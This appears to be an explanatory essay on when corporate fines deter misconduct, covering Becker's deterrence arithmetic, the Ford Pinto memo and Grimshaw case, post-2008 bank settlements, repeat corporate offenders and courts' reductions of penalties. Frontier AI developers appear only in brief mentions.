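# When corporate fines become a cost of doing business, and what would deter frontier AI developers

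## How a fine is meant to deter a company

A corporate fine is money that a court or regulator orders a company to pay for breaking a rule. A company cannot go to prison, so fines are the main punishment for firms that pollute, fix prices, hide defects in their products or misuse personal data. Some statutes set a maximum fine for each violation, some cap it at a share of the firm's annual worldwide revenue (a turnover cap), and some let it grow each day until the firm complies. The usual purpose of a fine is deterrence, which means making the violation unprofitable for the firm that committed it and for others that could do the same.

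People often complain that large companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, like rent or wages. According to *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025), shareholders may see penalties this way when the profits from misconduct exceed the fines and other consequences that the firm can expect. In principle, one can tell whether a given fine meets this condition by comparing those profits with the expected consequences. The calculation is the same for a car maker, a bank or a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), though the numbers are often hard to find.

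### The condition for deterrence

Suppose a company can gain an amount g by breaking a rule. The gain may be extra income, or a cost that the company avoids, such as a safety part it leaves out. With probability p the authorities catch the violation and impose a sanction, and the company then pays F. The expected penalty is p × F. A company that cares only about profit, and neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake, complies when

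p × F > g

If a violation is worth $100 million to a company and has a one-in-five chance of being sanctioned, the fine must exceed $500 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. If the law caps the fine at $300 million, the expected penalty is $60 million and the company gains $40 million on average, even if the authority imposes the maximum every time it wins a case. Under that cap, regulators could deter the violation only by raising the chance of sanction above one in three.

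The probability of a fine therefore matters as much as its size, and it depends on investigators finding the violation, building a case, and winning or settling it. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that only a third of the frauds committed by large listed companies are detected. If that is right, the fine would need to exceed three times the gain even if every detected fraud led to a penalty. The company also acts on its own estimate of that probability. The law-and-economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *law, public enforcement of* that extra spending on detection deters nobody until potential violators become aware of it.

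F includes everything the company hands over because of the violation, including disgorgement, an order to give up the profits made from unlawful conduct. Disgorgement alone cannot deter a profit-seeking company unless detection is certain, because the company breaks even if caught and keeps the profits if not. Settlements usually lower F, since a company that prefers to settle presumably expects to lose less that way than at trial. Tax relief, insurance and delay can lower it further. Other consequences add to the company's losses. *The Economics of Corporate Liability and Enforcement* (Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide, 2021) lists damages owed to business partners, exclusion from public contracts and harm to reputation.

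### Becker and the multiplier

Jeremy Bentham had worked out much of the theory of deterrence by 1789. Its modern form comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. The economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. His model is easy to apply to firms because it doesn't rely on a special theory of criminal character.

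Because the condition multiplies p by F, a government can lower one and raise the other without changing the expected penalty. A one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion fine and a one-in-two chance of a $200 million fine both carry an expected penalty of $100 million. Investigators cost money, while a fine moves money from the offender to the public, so the cheapest way to reach a given level of deterrence is to investigate rarely and fine heavily. But Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high, in which case p falls as F rises. Polinsky and Shavell add that people regard a very large sanction for a minor wrong as unfair, which is another reason governments do not set fines as high as possible.

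Becker's larger question was how many offences a society should put up with, given that preventing them is costly. If conviction were certain and cost nothing, he concluded, the fine should equal the harm that the offence does to others. If conviction is uncertain, the fine should be higher. Polinsky and Shavell write the rule as

F = h / p

where h is the harm. The factor 1/p is known as the multiplier. It offsets the chance of escape: the expected penalty becomes p × (h/p), which is simply h, so the company faces on average the full damage that it does.

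Suppose that the $100 million violation does $400 million of harm. With a one-in-five chance of sanction, the multiplier is five, so the fine is $2 billion. The expected fine is then $400 million, which exceeds the $100 million the company would gain, so it complies. A second company that would gain $600 million from the same act would go ahead, and according to this theory it should, because the act creates more value than it destroys. The earlier figure of $500 million is the minimum fine needed to deter the first company, whatever the size of the harm.

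Later work has qualified the rule. Polinsky and Shavell would raise the fine to include the government's cost of imposing it. They also argue that some under-deterrence is worth tolerating, because the last few violators whom extra enforcement would stop gain nearly as much as the harm they do, so stopping them costs more than it saves. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), they apply the same reasoning to private lawsuits and argue that civil courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which are sums beyond the victim's loss, only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. On this view, even disgraceful conduct needs no multiplier if it was bound to come to light. In *Deterrence and Damages* (1999), Craswell objects that dividing the harm by an average probability of punishment does not in general produce the right deterrence. Authorities rarely know the probability for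 an individual violation, so in practice the multiplier is more useful for identifying a fine that is several times too small than for setting the correct one.

### Harm, gain and revenue

A fine of h/p is harm-based, meaning that it is set by the damage the violation did to others. A gain-based fine is set by what the company earned or saved. If every violator were caught and courts measured harm and gain perfectly, either fine would deter a company from doing something that harms others by more than it benefits the company. But Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, show that courts' errors matter far more for gain-based fines. Suppose an act earns a company $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950. The company still makes $50 after the fine, so it commits the act whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A harm-based fine would deter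 the act even if the court badly misjudged the harm, as long as its estimate stayed above $1,000.

Their simulation used a population of one million, with gains and harms each ranging from $1 to $100. When the court could misjudge either quantity by up to $1, gain-based liability lost 32% of the achievable social benefit and harm-based liability lost less than 1%. When the court could misjudge harm by up to $25 but gain by only up to $1, gain-based liability lost 35% and harm-based liability lost 4%.

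Much of that gap comes from assuming that the court charges only the estimated gain. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a penalty equal to the gain plus a safety margin would largely solve the problem, and might be cheaper to administer. American racketeering law goes some way towards this by allowing fines of up to twice the gross profits. But the margin has to cover the chance that the company escapes sanction as well as errors in estimating the gain. If the chance of sanction is one in five, a fine of twice the gain is far too small.

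Whether a fine should be based on harm or gain depends on the conduct. Refining oil or shipping chemicals is useful work that sometimes hurts people, and the firm usually knows better than the regulator what each precaution would cost. A harm-based fine lets the firm weigh those costs against the damage. Where lawmakers want to stop the conduct altogether, as with fraud, there is no useful activity to protect, so the natural benchmark is the gain, raised to allow for the chance that the firm escapes punishment. A gain-based fine is also tempting where the harm is hard to express in money. A regulator can often work out what a factory saved by not installing pollution controls more easily than what the neighbours suffered, although Polinsky and Shavell warn that an underestimate of the saving would leave the factory polluting. But in a model by Admati and colleagues, which starts from enforcement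 too weak to deter, basing fines on harm instead of profit can lead to more harm once shareholders adjust how they pay their managers.

Revenue measures neither the gain from a violation nor the probability of sanction. It appeals to lawmakers because it appears in the accounts and is loosely related to how many people a violation can reach and how much the firm can pay. Suppose a company with revenue of $100 billion saves $20 million by skipping a required test and is fined $200 million. The fine is only 0.2% of revenue, but it is ten times the gain, so it would deter at any probability of sanction above one in ten. A company with revenue of $1 billion that makes $150 million from a violation and is fined $100 million loses a tenth of its revenue but still profits, even if it was certain to be caught. The mismatch is worse when a firm breaks a rule to secure a market from which it expects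 to earn later, because its current revenue may be small and its gain very large.

Bentham thought that fines should always depend on the offender's wealth, since a fixed sum hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Becker disagreed and based the fine only on the harm. Becker's view is stronger for companies, at least where deterrence is the aim, because a dollar of expected penalty cancels a dollar of expected profit at a large firm or a small one. A larger company should face a larger fine only where its size goes with a larger gain, a larger harm or a better chance of escaping punishment.

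### Where the arithmetic fails

A company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose that a firm with assets of $1 billion runs a storage site where an accident would do $10 billion of damage, and that the chance of an accident is 1% a year. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $10 million, because bankruptcy caps its loss at $1 billion. It will turn down a $50 million safety system that would remove the danger, even though the system is well worth its price to everyone else. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay the penalty or damages in full, and raising the fine does not deter such a firm any further.

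One remedy is to penalise the dangerous act without waiting for an accident. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. If inspectors reliably find such tanks, a fine of $100 million for keeping one matches the expected harm, and the firm can afford it. But someone must estimate the danger in advance, which is harder than adding up the damage afterwards. For cases where the harm exceeds the offender's resources, Becker proposed supplementing fines with other punishments, such as prison. The nearest equivalents for a company are losing the right to operate in a market or having the people who run it prosecuted.

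The condition p × F > g treats the company as a single decision-maker, although its employees and managers have their own incentives. In the simplest version of the theory this is not a problem, because a firm that expects to pay for the harm has every reason to supervise its staff and write contracts that discourage violations. But an employee can lose only a job and some savings, and a manager who expects a large bonus this year and expects to leave before any investigation ends may rationally take a risk that is bad for the firm. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the threat of prison for individuals can be worthwhile even when the firm could pay the optimal fine. They observed in their 1998 paper that punitive damages against corporations often punish shareholders and customers without adding to the punishment of the culpable employees. Shareholders may also prefer the violation, and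 can then write pay contracts that offset the fine.

Fines can also be so high that they cause over-deterrence, where firms give up conduct worth more than the harm it risks. A drug company might abandon a useful medicine, or a manufacturer might spend heavily on precautions that protect hardly anyone. Calandrillo (2012) argues that enormous punitive awards driven by moral offence can have this effect and raise prices. Vague rules make over-deterrence worse, because a firm that cannot tell what is legal may avoid lawful conduct for fear of being wrongly found at fault. Very high penalties for small violations can also weaken the incentive to prevent large ones. If a minor spill already draws the maximum fine, a company that has had one saves nothing in fines by preventing a major one. Over-deterrence is a weaker objection when the conduct has less value, so it counts for little against a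 fine for fraud.

Governments also have a motive to limit fines because a crippling one may remove a competitor from the market. Auriol and colleagues studied this trade-off and reviewed 50 cases from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They judged that enforcement in these countries fell short of what deterrence required, though it came closer in competition cases than in foreign bribery or money laundering cases.

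### Prices and sanctions

Becker called a fine "the price of an offense" and thought a prison term was also a price, measured in time. In a 1984 article, *Prices and Sanctions*, the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. A parking meter charges a price, while the penalty for blocking a fire exit is a sanction, and paying it doesn't give the driver the right to park there. When a company pays a fine and carries on, the fine has failed if it is a sanction. If it is a price, the company has done nothing wrong, provided the sum covers the harm.

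People do not always distinguish a fine from a price. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine, while the other four changed nothing. The fine was 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, payable with the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

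Late pick-ups at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week per centre before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. They did not fall back when the centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and averaged about 19 over the last four weeks. The four comparison centres stayed between 8 and 10 throughout.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that parents learned from the fine how far the centre would go. The contract had not covered lateness, and parents may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude a child whose parents came late too often. Once the centre set a fine of 10 shekels, they concluded that nothing worse was coming, and removing the fine did not bring the fear back. The second explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness. They had seen it as imposing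 on a teacher's kindness, but came to see it as buying a service, and continued to see it that way after the price dropped to zero.

The experiment does not refute the deterrence condition. The fine was small compared with the convenience of coming late, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Detection was also certain, which is rare for corporate violations. The fined group was parents at six centres, which is weak evidence about how boards of directors behave. The explanation from guilt applies only partly to companies. A company can't feel guilt, but its engineers and lawyers can, and they may object less to a practice once it has a known cost.

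The explanation based on information fits companies better. A firm that breaks a new or untested rule does not know how bad the consequences could be, and may hold back for fear of losing a licence or facing prosecution. A first settlement for a modest sum, with no change to the business and no action against individuals, lets that firm and its competitors estimate the penalty for future violations. If that penalty is smaller than the gain from breaking the rule, the settlement may weaken deterrence.

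## The Ford Pinto memo, 1973–1981

Ford's handling of the Pinto is the usual example of a company treating deaths as a cost of doing business. From the 1971 model year, Ford sold this small car with the fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could puncture it. In the popular story, Ford knew that the tank was dangerous and could have fixed it for $11 a car, but left it alone after calculating that compensating burn victims and their families would cost less.

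Most people know the story from *Pinto Madness*, Mark Dowie's 1977 article in Mother Jones. Dowie reported that Ford gave itself just under 25 months to develop the Pinto, when about 43 was normal, so it was already making the production machinery when crash tests exposed the weakness of the fuel tank. Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the car, wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Dowie estimated that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. He blamed the long delay in fixing the car on an internal cost-benefit analysis, in which the changes cost more than the value assigned to the lives they would save.

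Dowie also reported that Ford had sent the analysis to the US Department of Transportation, and that the dollar value of a life in it came from the department's safety regulator. The popular story leaves out both facts.

### The calculation

E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby wrote the analysis at Ford in 1973. They compared the cost of a design change that would reduce fuel leaks after crashes with the value of the deaths, injuries and vehicle losses that it would prevent. The economist Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, reproduces their figures:

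| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.6 million** |
| Cars changed | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks changed | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
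| **Total cost** | | | **$137.5 million** |

On these figures, the change would have cost almost three times what it was worth, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. Grush and Saunby assumed one serious injury for every death. Dowie quoted a burn specialist who put the ratio at ten to one. With 1,800 injuries instead of 180, the benefit rises to about $158 million, which exceeds the cost of the change.

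A value of life above roughly $690,000 would also have reversed the result. Viscusi thinks $200,000 was far too low because it mainly reflected the victim's lost future earnings. Economists now prefer the value of a statistical life, which they infer from how much money people accept in exchange for small risks. If workers each accept an extra $910 a year for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job, 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The Department of Transportation used that figure in 2013. Prices rose about fivefold between 1973 and 2013, so it equals about $1.7 million in 1973 money, well above the $690,000 break-even value.

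### What the memo was for

The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected the popular story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Grush and Saunby wrote the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as part of Ford's case against a proposed fuel-leakage standard. Their calculation covered 12.5 million new cars and light trucks from every manufacturer in the American market, while Ford was building about half a million Pintos a year. It concerned fuel leaks after rollovers, whereas the Pinto was notorious for its weakness in rear-end collisions. Viscusi also reports that the calculation concerned rollovers, yet the heading on his copy of the table describes it as a calculation about the Pinto's gas tank.

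The $200,000 figure also came from outside Ford. Viscusi traces it to typical court awards, but Dowie's account, that Ford rounded down the $200,725 NHTSA had published in 1972, fits the number better. The timing also contradicts the popular story, because Ford put the Pinto into production in August 1970, three years before Grush and Saunby wrote.

The memo also did not estimate what Ford would have to pay in lawsuits. The $200,000 was the loss to society from a death, whoever bore it. To estimate its own liability, Ford would have needed the number of fires in Ford vehicles, the share of victims who would sue and win, and the size of the awards and settlements. Of the terms in the deterrence condition, the memo estimates the harm, across the whole industry, but not the probability or size of a sanction.

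Schwartz also put the number of people killed in Pinto rear-end fires at 27, not in the thousands, according to the trade magazine WardsAuto. The memo is still not admirable, because Ford used a low value of life and a doubtful count of injuries to argue against a safety rule. But Ford made the argument openly, to a regulator that had supplied the most important number.

### What Ford knew about the tank

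Better evidence against Ford comes from *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a lawsuit the California Court of Appeal decided in 1981. In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The Pinto burst into flames. Gray died of her burns a few days later, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived but was permanently disfigured.

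Ford had crash-tested the design before selling it. At 21 miles per hour, the impact drove the tank forward against the axle housing, where exposed bolts could puncture it. In other Ford tests, a rubber bladder inside the tank prevented leaks at 21 miles per hour, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31. A smooth axle housing would have cost $2.10 a car, a shield in front of the tank $2.35, and a nylon bladder $5.25 to $8. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have fitted a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space. Together, these changes would have kept the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car like the one that hit Gray.

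A report from April 1971, exhibit 125 at the trial, comes closer to the popular story than the memo. In it, Ford engineers recommended waiting until 1976, instead of 1974, to fit the fuel tanks of all Ford cars, including the Pinto, with bladders or padded covers at $4 to $8 a car. The delay would save $20.9 million. Ford was weighing its own costs on its own cars, and a vice president chaired the meeting that discussed the report. But the judges describe its estimate of savings and no estimate of deaths or damages. The trial evidence therefore supports the charge that Ford knew of a cheap remedy and put it off to save money, but doesn't show that Ford first calculated what the victims would cost.

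The appeal court's account calls for some caution, because an appeal court must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that won. Much of the testimony about what executives knew also came from Harley Copp, a former head of crash testing whom Ford had pushed out. Copp said he lost his job for speaking up about safety, while Ford blamed absences and poor work. But his successor confirmed that the test results had gone up the chain of command.

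### What Ford paid

The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and awarded Gray's family about $560,000. The trial judge thought the punitive award excessive, partly because it was more than forty times the compensation, and cut it to $3.5 million. The Supreme Court had not yet set constitutional limits on such awards. The appeal court upheld the reduced award. Ford had a net worth of $7.7 billion and had earned $983 million after tax in 1976, so $3.5 million was about 0.05% of its net worth and 0.36% of that year's income, or a little over a day's profit. The percentages in the appeal court's opinion are about ten times too low.

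The Court of Appeals of California feared that a manufacturer might find it cheaper to pay compensation than to remove a defect. It wrote that an award small enough to write off as "a part of the cost of doing business" would not deter anyone, and that an effective award would affect the company's prices. The judges thought $3.5 million met this standard, but it is hard to see how. Spread over one year's production of Pintos, the award comes to $7 a car, roughly the price of the bladder that Ford had left out for years.

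When Dowie's article appeared, more than two million Pintos from before the 1977 model year were on the road. Fitting each with a rubber bladder, at Dowie's price of $5.08, would have cost at least $10 million, and the $15.30 package at least $31 million. The reduced punitive award in *Grimshaw* was about a third of the first sum and a ninth of the second. Including compensation, Ford owed about $6.6 million in the case, so two such judgments would have exceeded the cost of the bladders, and five the cost of the package. Ford settled other cases, carried insurance above the first $2 million, and would not tell Dowie how much it had set aside. It may eventually have lost money on the Pinto's tank, particularly after the 1978 recall. But deterrence depends on what a company expects when it makes the decision, and in 1970 Ford had little reason to expect a large award. By its own account, $3.5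 million was many times the highest punitive award that had survived in California.

Regulators posed even less of a threat. The federal standard for rear-end collisions did not apply until the 1977 model year, so earlier Pintos did not violate it. Even when a carmaker broke a standard, federal law capped fines at $1,000 per vehicle and $800,000 for a related series of violations. The higher cap was less than a twenty-fifth of the $20.9 million that Ford's engineers expected to save by waiting. The appeal judges cited these weak penalties as a reason for allowing large punitive awards.

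Criminal penalties were smaller still. In 1978 three girls burned to death in Indiana after a vehicle struck their Pinto from behind, and prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, the first such charge against a carmaker over a faulty design. The law professor Epstein wrote at the time that Ford got the trial moved from Elkhart to Winamac, a small town some fifty miles away, on the ground that local prejudice ruled out a fair hearing. The jury deliberated at length, according to the writer Gavin, and acquitted Ford in 1980. A conviction on all three counts would have carried a fine of at most $30,000, enough to put the $15.30 package in fewer than 2,000 cars, or less than two days' production. The harm to Ford would have come mainly from damage to its reputation and from later civil suits.

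### Do juries punish the calculation itself?

Ford's critics objected both to putting a price on lives and to the price itself. Viscusi suspected that juries punish companies for making such calculations, even when they make them properly. In his 2000 article *Corporate risk analysis*, he reported an experiment with almost 500 adults eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system, or $4 million per life. The company had declined, people had died, and courts had awarded each victim's family $800,000. The participants then decided whether to add punitive damages.

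When the company had done no cost-benefit analysis, 85% of jurors favoured punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million. When it had done one that valued each life at $800,000, jurors were about as likely to punish it, but the median award rose to $3.5 million. In another version, the company used the regulator's own value at the time, $3 million per life. The safer system still cost more than its estimated benefits, so the company had made the right choice by the government's method, but the median award rose to $10 million. Viscusi suggests that jurors took the company's number as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it for the award to have any effect.

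A follow-up tested two other scenarios. If an engineer had done the analysis and the company had ignored it, 89% favoured punitive damages, with a median of $3 million. If the company explained that similar studies had led it to adopt other safety features, support fell to 76% and the median to $1 million, the same as for a company that had done no analysis. Viscusi also gave mock jurors model instructions for setting an efficient award and found that they could not or would not follow the instructions.

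MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that the main result was unsurprising after the outcry over the Pinto. The participants were also individuals reading a short description, whereas the *Grimshaw* jury sat through a six-month trial. Deliberation might not help, though. Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviews a book of such experiments, co-written by Viscusi, in which group discussion made awards larger and more erratic. Judges seem steadier. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors. Judges can also reduce a verdict, as one did for Ford.

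Jurors also have reason to care about such documents because punitive damages in California required a company to have consciously disregarded a danger, and a written estimate of deaths is good evidence that it knew of one. This gives companies a perverse incentive not to estimate the risk, since victims then have less evidence to use in court and the company's expected penalty falls without anything becoming safer. Any firm that might estimate deaths before releasing a product, including a frontier developer, has the same incentive.

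Viscusi believes that American carmakers responded in this way. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a fuel-tank fire, after seeing a 1973 memo that also valued a life at $200,000. By the time of its ignition-switch scandal in 2014, the company had told staff to avoid the word "defect", and the 315-page report of its internal investigation mentioned no study of the switch's safety. Viscusi concedes that nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused this. The regulator fined General Motors $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report a fault that had killed at least 13 people and would have cost about $100 million to repair. Viscusi calculates that if the company had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the right penalty for 13 deaths was $1.18 billion.

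He would bar plaintiffs from using a company's risk analysis against it if the company follows the government's methods and uses the government's value of life. The company would lose this protection if its analysis favoured the safer design and it rejected that design anyway. The protection would not have covered exhibit 125, in which, by the court's account, Ford's engineers counted what the company would save by waiting and put no value on the lives at risk.

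## Bank settlements after the 2008 financial crisis

The punitive award Ford paid in *Grimshaw* was little more than a day's profit. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks agreed to pay American authorities sums closer to a year's profit. The largest settlements concerned mortgage-backed securities, which are investments that pay out from the repayments on large pools of home loans. Banks had told investors that the loans met their lending standards when they knew many did not.

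In November 2013 the Justice Department (2013) announced a $13 billion settlement with JPMorgan Chase, then the largest with a single company. Nine months later it announced a $16.65 billion settlement with Bank of America. The table compares each settlement with the bank's revenue and profit in the previous year.

| | JPMorgan Chase | Bank of America |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty to the Justice Department | $2 billion | $5 billion |
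| Other federal and state claims | $7 billion | about $4.7 billion |
| Relief for borrowers | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| **Headline penalty** | **$13 billion** | **$16.65 billion** |
| Revenue, previous year | $97 billion | $89 billion |
| Profit, previous year | $21.3 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Headline penalty as share of revenue | 13% | 19% |
| Headline penalty as share of profit | 61% | 146% |

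Scannell and Hall (2014) reported that by early August 2014 banks had paid more than $50 billion that year to resolve government investigations, already more than in all of 2013.

Attorney General Eric Holder said that the Bank of America settlement went "far beyond 'the cost of doing business'". The settlement was large, but neither announcement includes an estimate of what the bank gained. The loans came under scrutiny because house prices collapsed and investors lost money. A bank selling these securities in 2006 may have thought it had little chance of being caught while prices kept rising.

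Much of the misconduct also took place at companies that the two banks bought during the crisis. JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Bank of America bought Countrywide and Merrill Lynch. The shareholders who paid in 2013 and 2014 were often not the ones who had profited. Bank of America's chief executive said that settling was in shareholders' best interests, and The Washington Times (2014) noted that investors seemed at first to agree. Investors had known for weeks that a settlement of about this size was coming, so their reaction doesn't mean that the penalty was cheap.

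### Did misconduct fall?

The American government publishes yearly figures for murder and robbery but has none for corporate crime, so it cannot check whether record fines reduced such crime. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin (2021) looked for an answer in three measures that might rise and fall with misconduct.

The first was suspicious activity reports, which banks must file when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or certain other crimes. Lund and Sarin counted only reports that named an insider, such as an employee, a director or a controlling shareholder. These rose between 2012 and 2019 at every agency that receives them. The second was customers' complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which rose from 2015 to mid-2019 for every product type except mortgages. The third was whistleblowers' tips to the Securities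 and Exchange Commission, which rose in nearly every year from 2011 to 2018.

All three could have risen without any increase in misconduct. Banks hired more compliance staff after the crisis and had more reason to fear regulators. The complaints database and the whistleblower programme were both new in 2011, and the programme pays 10% to 30% of what the authorities recover in large cases. Lund and Sarin acknowledge this but reply that the reports began to rise at different times for different agencies, and that mortgage complaints fell, which would be odd if customers were just learning about the database.

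Their reply is only partly convincing, because two of their own examples suggest that complaints follow publicity. Credit card complaints about Wells Fargo nearly doubled in the last three months of 2016, just after the scandal over its fake accounts broke, though the bank had opened those accounts between 2011 and 2015. Student loan complaints jumped in early 2017, when the bureau sued the lender Navient. The insider reports can also include cases of employees stealing from their own bank, which is not really corporate crime. The three sources are consistent with rising misconduct but cannot establish it.

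### Repeat offenders

Lund and Sarin also studied repeat corporate offenders, using data on federal prosecutions collected by the legal scholar Brandon Garrett. They counted a listed company as a repeat offender if prosecutors had brought more than one case against it between 2001 and 2018, including cases settled without a conviction. After merging cases about the same misconduct, they had 348 prosecutions of 272 companies, 51 of which were repeat offenders. The share of prosecutions that involved a repeat offender rose from 7% in 2010 to 28% in 2011 and peaked at 50% in 2015.

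*The Cost of Doing Business*, an earlier draft by Lund and Sarin (2020), gives the figures behind their best-known result, that repeat offenders are much larger and pay far less relative to their size. The last two rows below are further calculations from those figures.

| | One-time offenders (221) | Repeat offenders (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | $122 million | $256 million |
| Average assets | $58 billion | $588 billion |
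| Average revenue | $26 billion | $63 billion |
| Penalty as share of assets, averaged across firms | 16.84% | 0.22% |
| Penalty as share of revenue, averaged across firms | 19.28% | 0.55% |
| Average penalty divided by average assets | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| Average penalty divided by average revenue | 0.47% | 0.41% |

Averaged across firms, one-time offenders paid about 80 times as much as repeat offenders relative to assets and 35 times as much relative to revenue. But a few tiny companies can dominate such an average. A firm with revenue of $1 million and a fine of $20 million would add nine percentage points to the average for 221 firms. Among one-time offenders, the standard deviation of the penalty as a share of assets is 188 percentage points, so a few extreme cases evidently drive the average. Dividing the average penalty by the average firm size gives large firms more weight, and the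 gap then shrinks to a factor of five for assets and almost disappears for revenue. Assets are also a misleading measure of size here, because many repeat offenders are banks, which hold far more assets per dollar of revenue than other companies do.

The evidence supports a more modest version of the finding. Repeat offenders paid about twice as much in dollars as first-time offenders, but no more as a share of revenue. The average penalty was 0.61% of revenue for a first offence, 0.55% for a second and 0.41% for later ones.

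The rise in recidivism is harder to interpret. With only about 19 prosecutions a year, a few cases could change the yearly share a lot. The peak year, 2015, was unusual because a Justice Department programme let Swiss banks avoid prosecution by disclosing American taxpayers' accounts. Large companies may appear more often because they have more employees who could break the law, or because prosecutors prefer famous targets. *Building Better Compliance*, a published response that praises the study, points out that these figures record what enforcers did, not how well companies complied.

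### Why prosecutors ask less of large firms

Lund and Sarin suggest several reasons why penalties do not rise in proportion to the size of the company. The law often caps the fine. After a gas pipeline owned by the Californian utility PG&E exploded in 2010 and killed eight people, a jury convicted the company of several felonies, but the maximum fine was $3 million. Where the law allows more, a prosecutor may have little reason to ask for it, because a $1 billion fine makes headlines whether it is a tenth of a company's revenue or a hundredth. Proportionate fines for large companies would also be very large. A fine of 16% of Volkswagen's assets, close to the average share for one-time offenders, would have been $81 billion. Companies that often settle may also get better at negotiating.

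Woll (2022), in *Corporate Prosecutions*, analysed federal cases and found that foreign companies were more likely to be fined than American ones and paid 6.6 times as much on average in comparable cases. She attributes this partly to foreign companies' weaker political influence.

The reason officials give most often is collateral consequences, meaning the harm a penalty does to people who had no part in the offence. If a large employer fails, its staff lose their jobs, and if it is a bank, depositors, borrowers and other banks may suffer too. Since 1999, the Justice Department's guidance to prosecutors has been to weigh such harm before charging a company.

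In June 2002, a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and shredded documents about it. The firm closed within months and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. As Woll explains, clients and investors can destroy a company before the courts reach a final decision. After the firm's collapse, prosecutors became more cautious, and from 2003 they made much more use of agreements that let a company avoid conviction if it pays and reforms.

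In December 2012, the British bank HSBC entered a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department. It admitted that Latin American drug cartels had laundered money through it and paid $1.9 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit. A congressional staff report later found that the department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecution, but its leaders overruled them for fear of harming the financial system.

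HSBC made two more such deals, paying just over $100 million in 2018 for fraud in currency trades made in 2010 and 2011, and $192 million in 2019 for helping Americans evade tax between 2000 and 2010. Both offenses came before the 2012 settlement, so the later deals do not support Lund and Sarin's suggestion that the first penalty failed to deter the bank. Their whole count of repeat offenders has the same problem, because it relies on when prosecutors acted rather than when the company broke the law. The later deals do show that a criminal history did not stop prosecutors from offering HSBC the same kind of agreement.

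### How often officials reduce penalties

In *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure*, Atkinson (2023) found that at least 96% of federal penalties by value come from agencies whose rules let them consider the collateral harm a penalty would cause or a company's ability to pay. Judges may also set a fine below the normal range if the full amount would threaten a company's survival. In records of 1,911 businesses sentenced between 2002 and 2020, Atkinson found that judges reduced the fine for 54.2% of companies in financial distress, but also for 20.5% of solvent, operating companies.

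Most of these companies were small, with an average of 206 employees where the records give a number. Reductions are rarer among listed companies but can be very large. Atkinson used a set of 486 settlements with listed companies from 1997 to 2011, in which 20 companies had their fines cut because they supposedly could not pay. The normal range under the guidelines can be calculated for 13 of them. Those 13 paid a total of $1.08 billion, when the guidelines called for between $9.2 billion and $10.8 billion.

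He argues that officials often confuse a shortage of cash with an inability to pay. Hynix, a South Korean chipmaker, pleaded guilty to price fixing in 2005. The recommended fine under the guidelines was at least $268 million, but prosecutors accepted $185 million, payable over five years without interest, partly because they feared the company would fail. Hynix had less cash than it owed within the year, but its shares were worth about $2.2 billion and it had just earned an operating profit of $310 million in one quarter, so it could probably have borrowed the difference. Ten of the 13 listed companies had a market value above the maximum fine.

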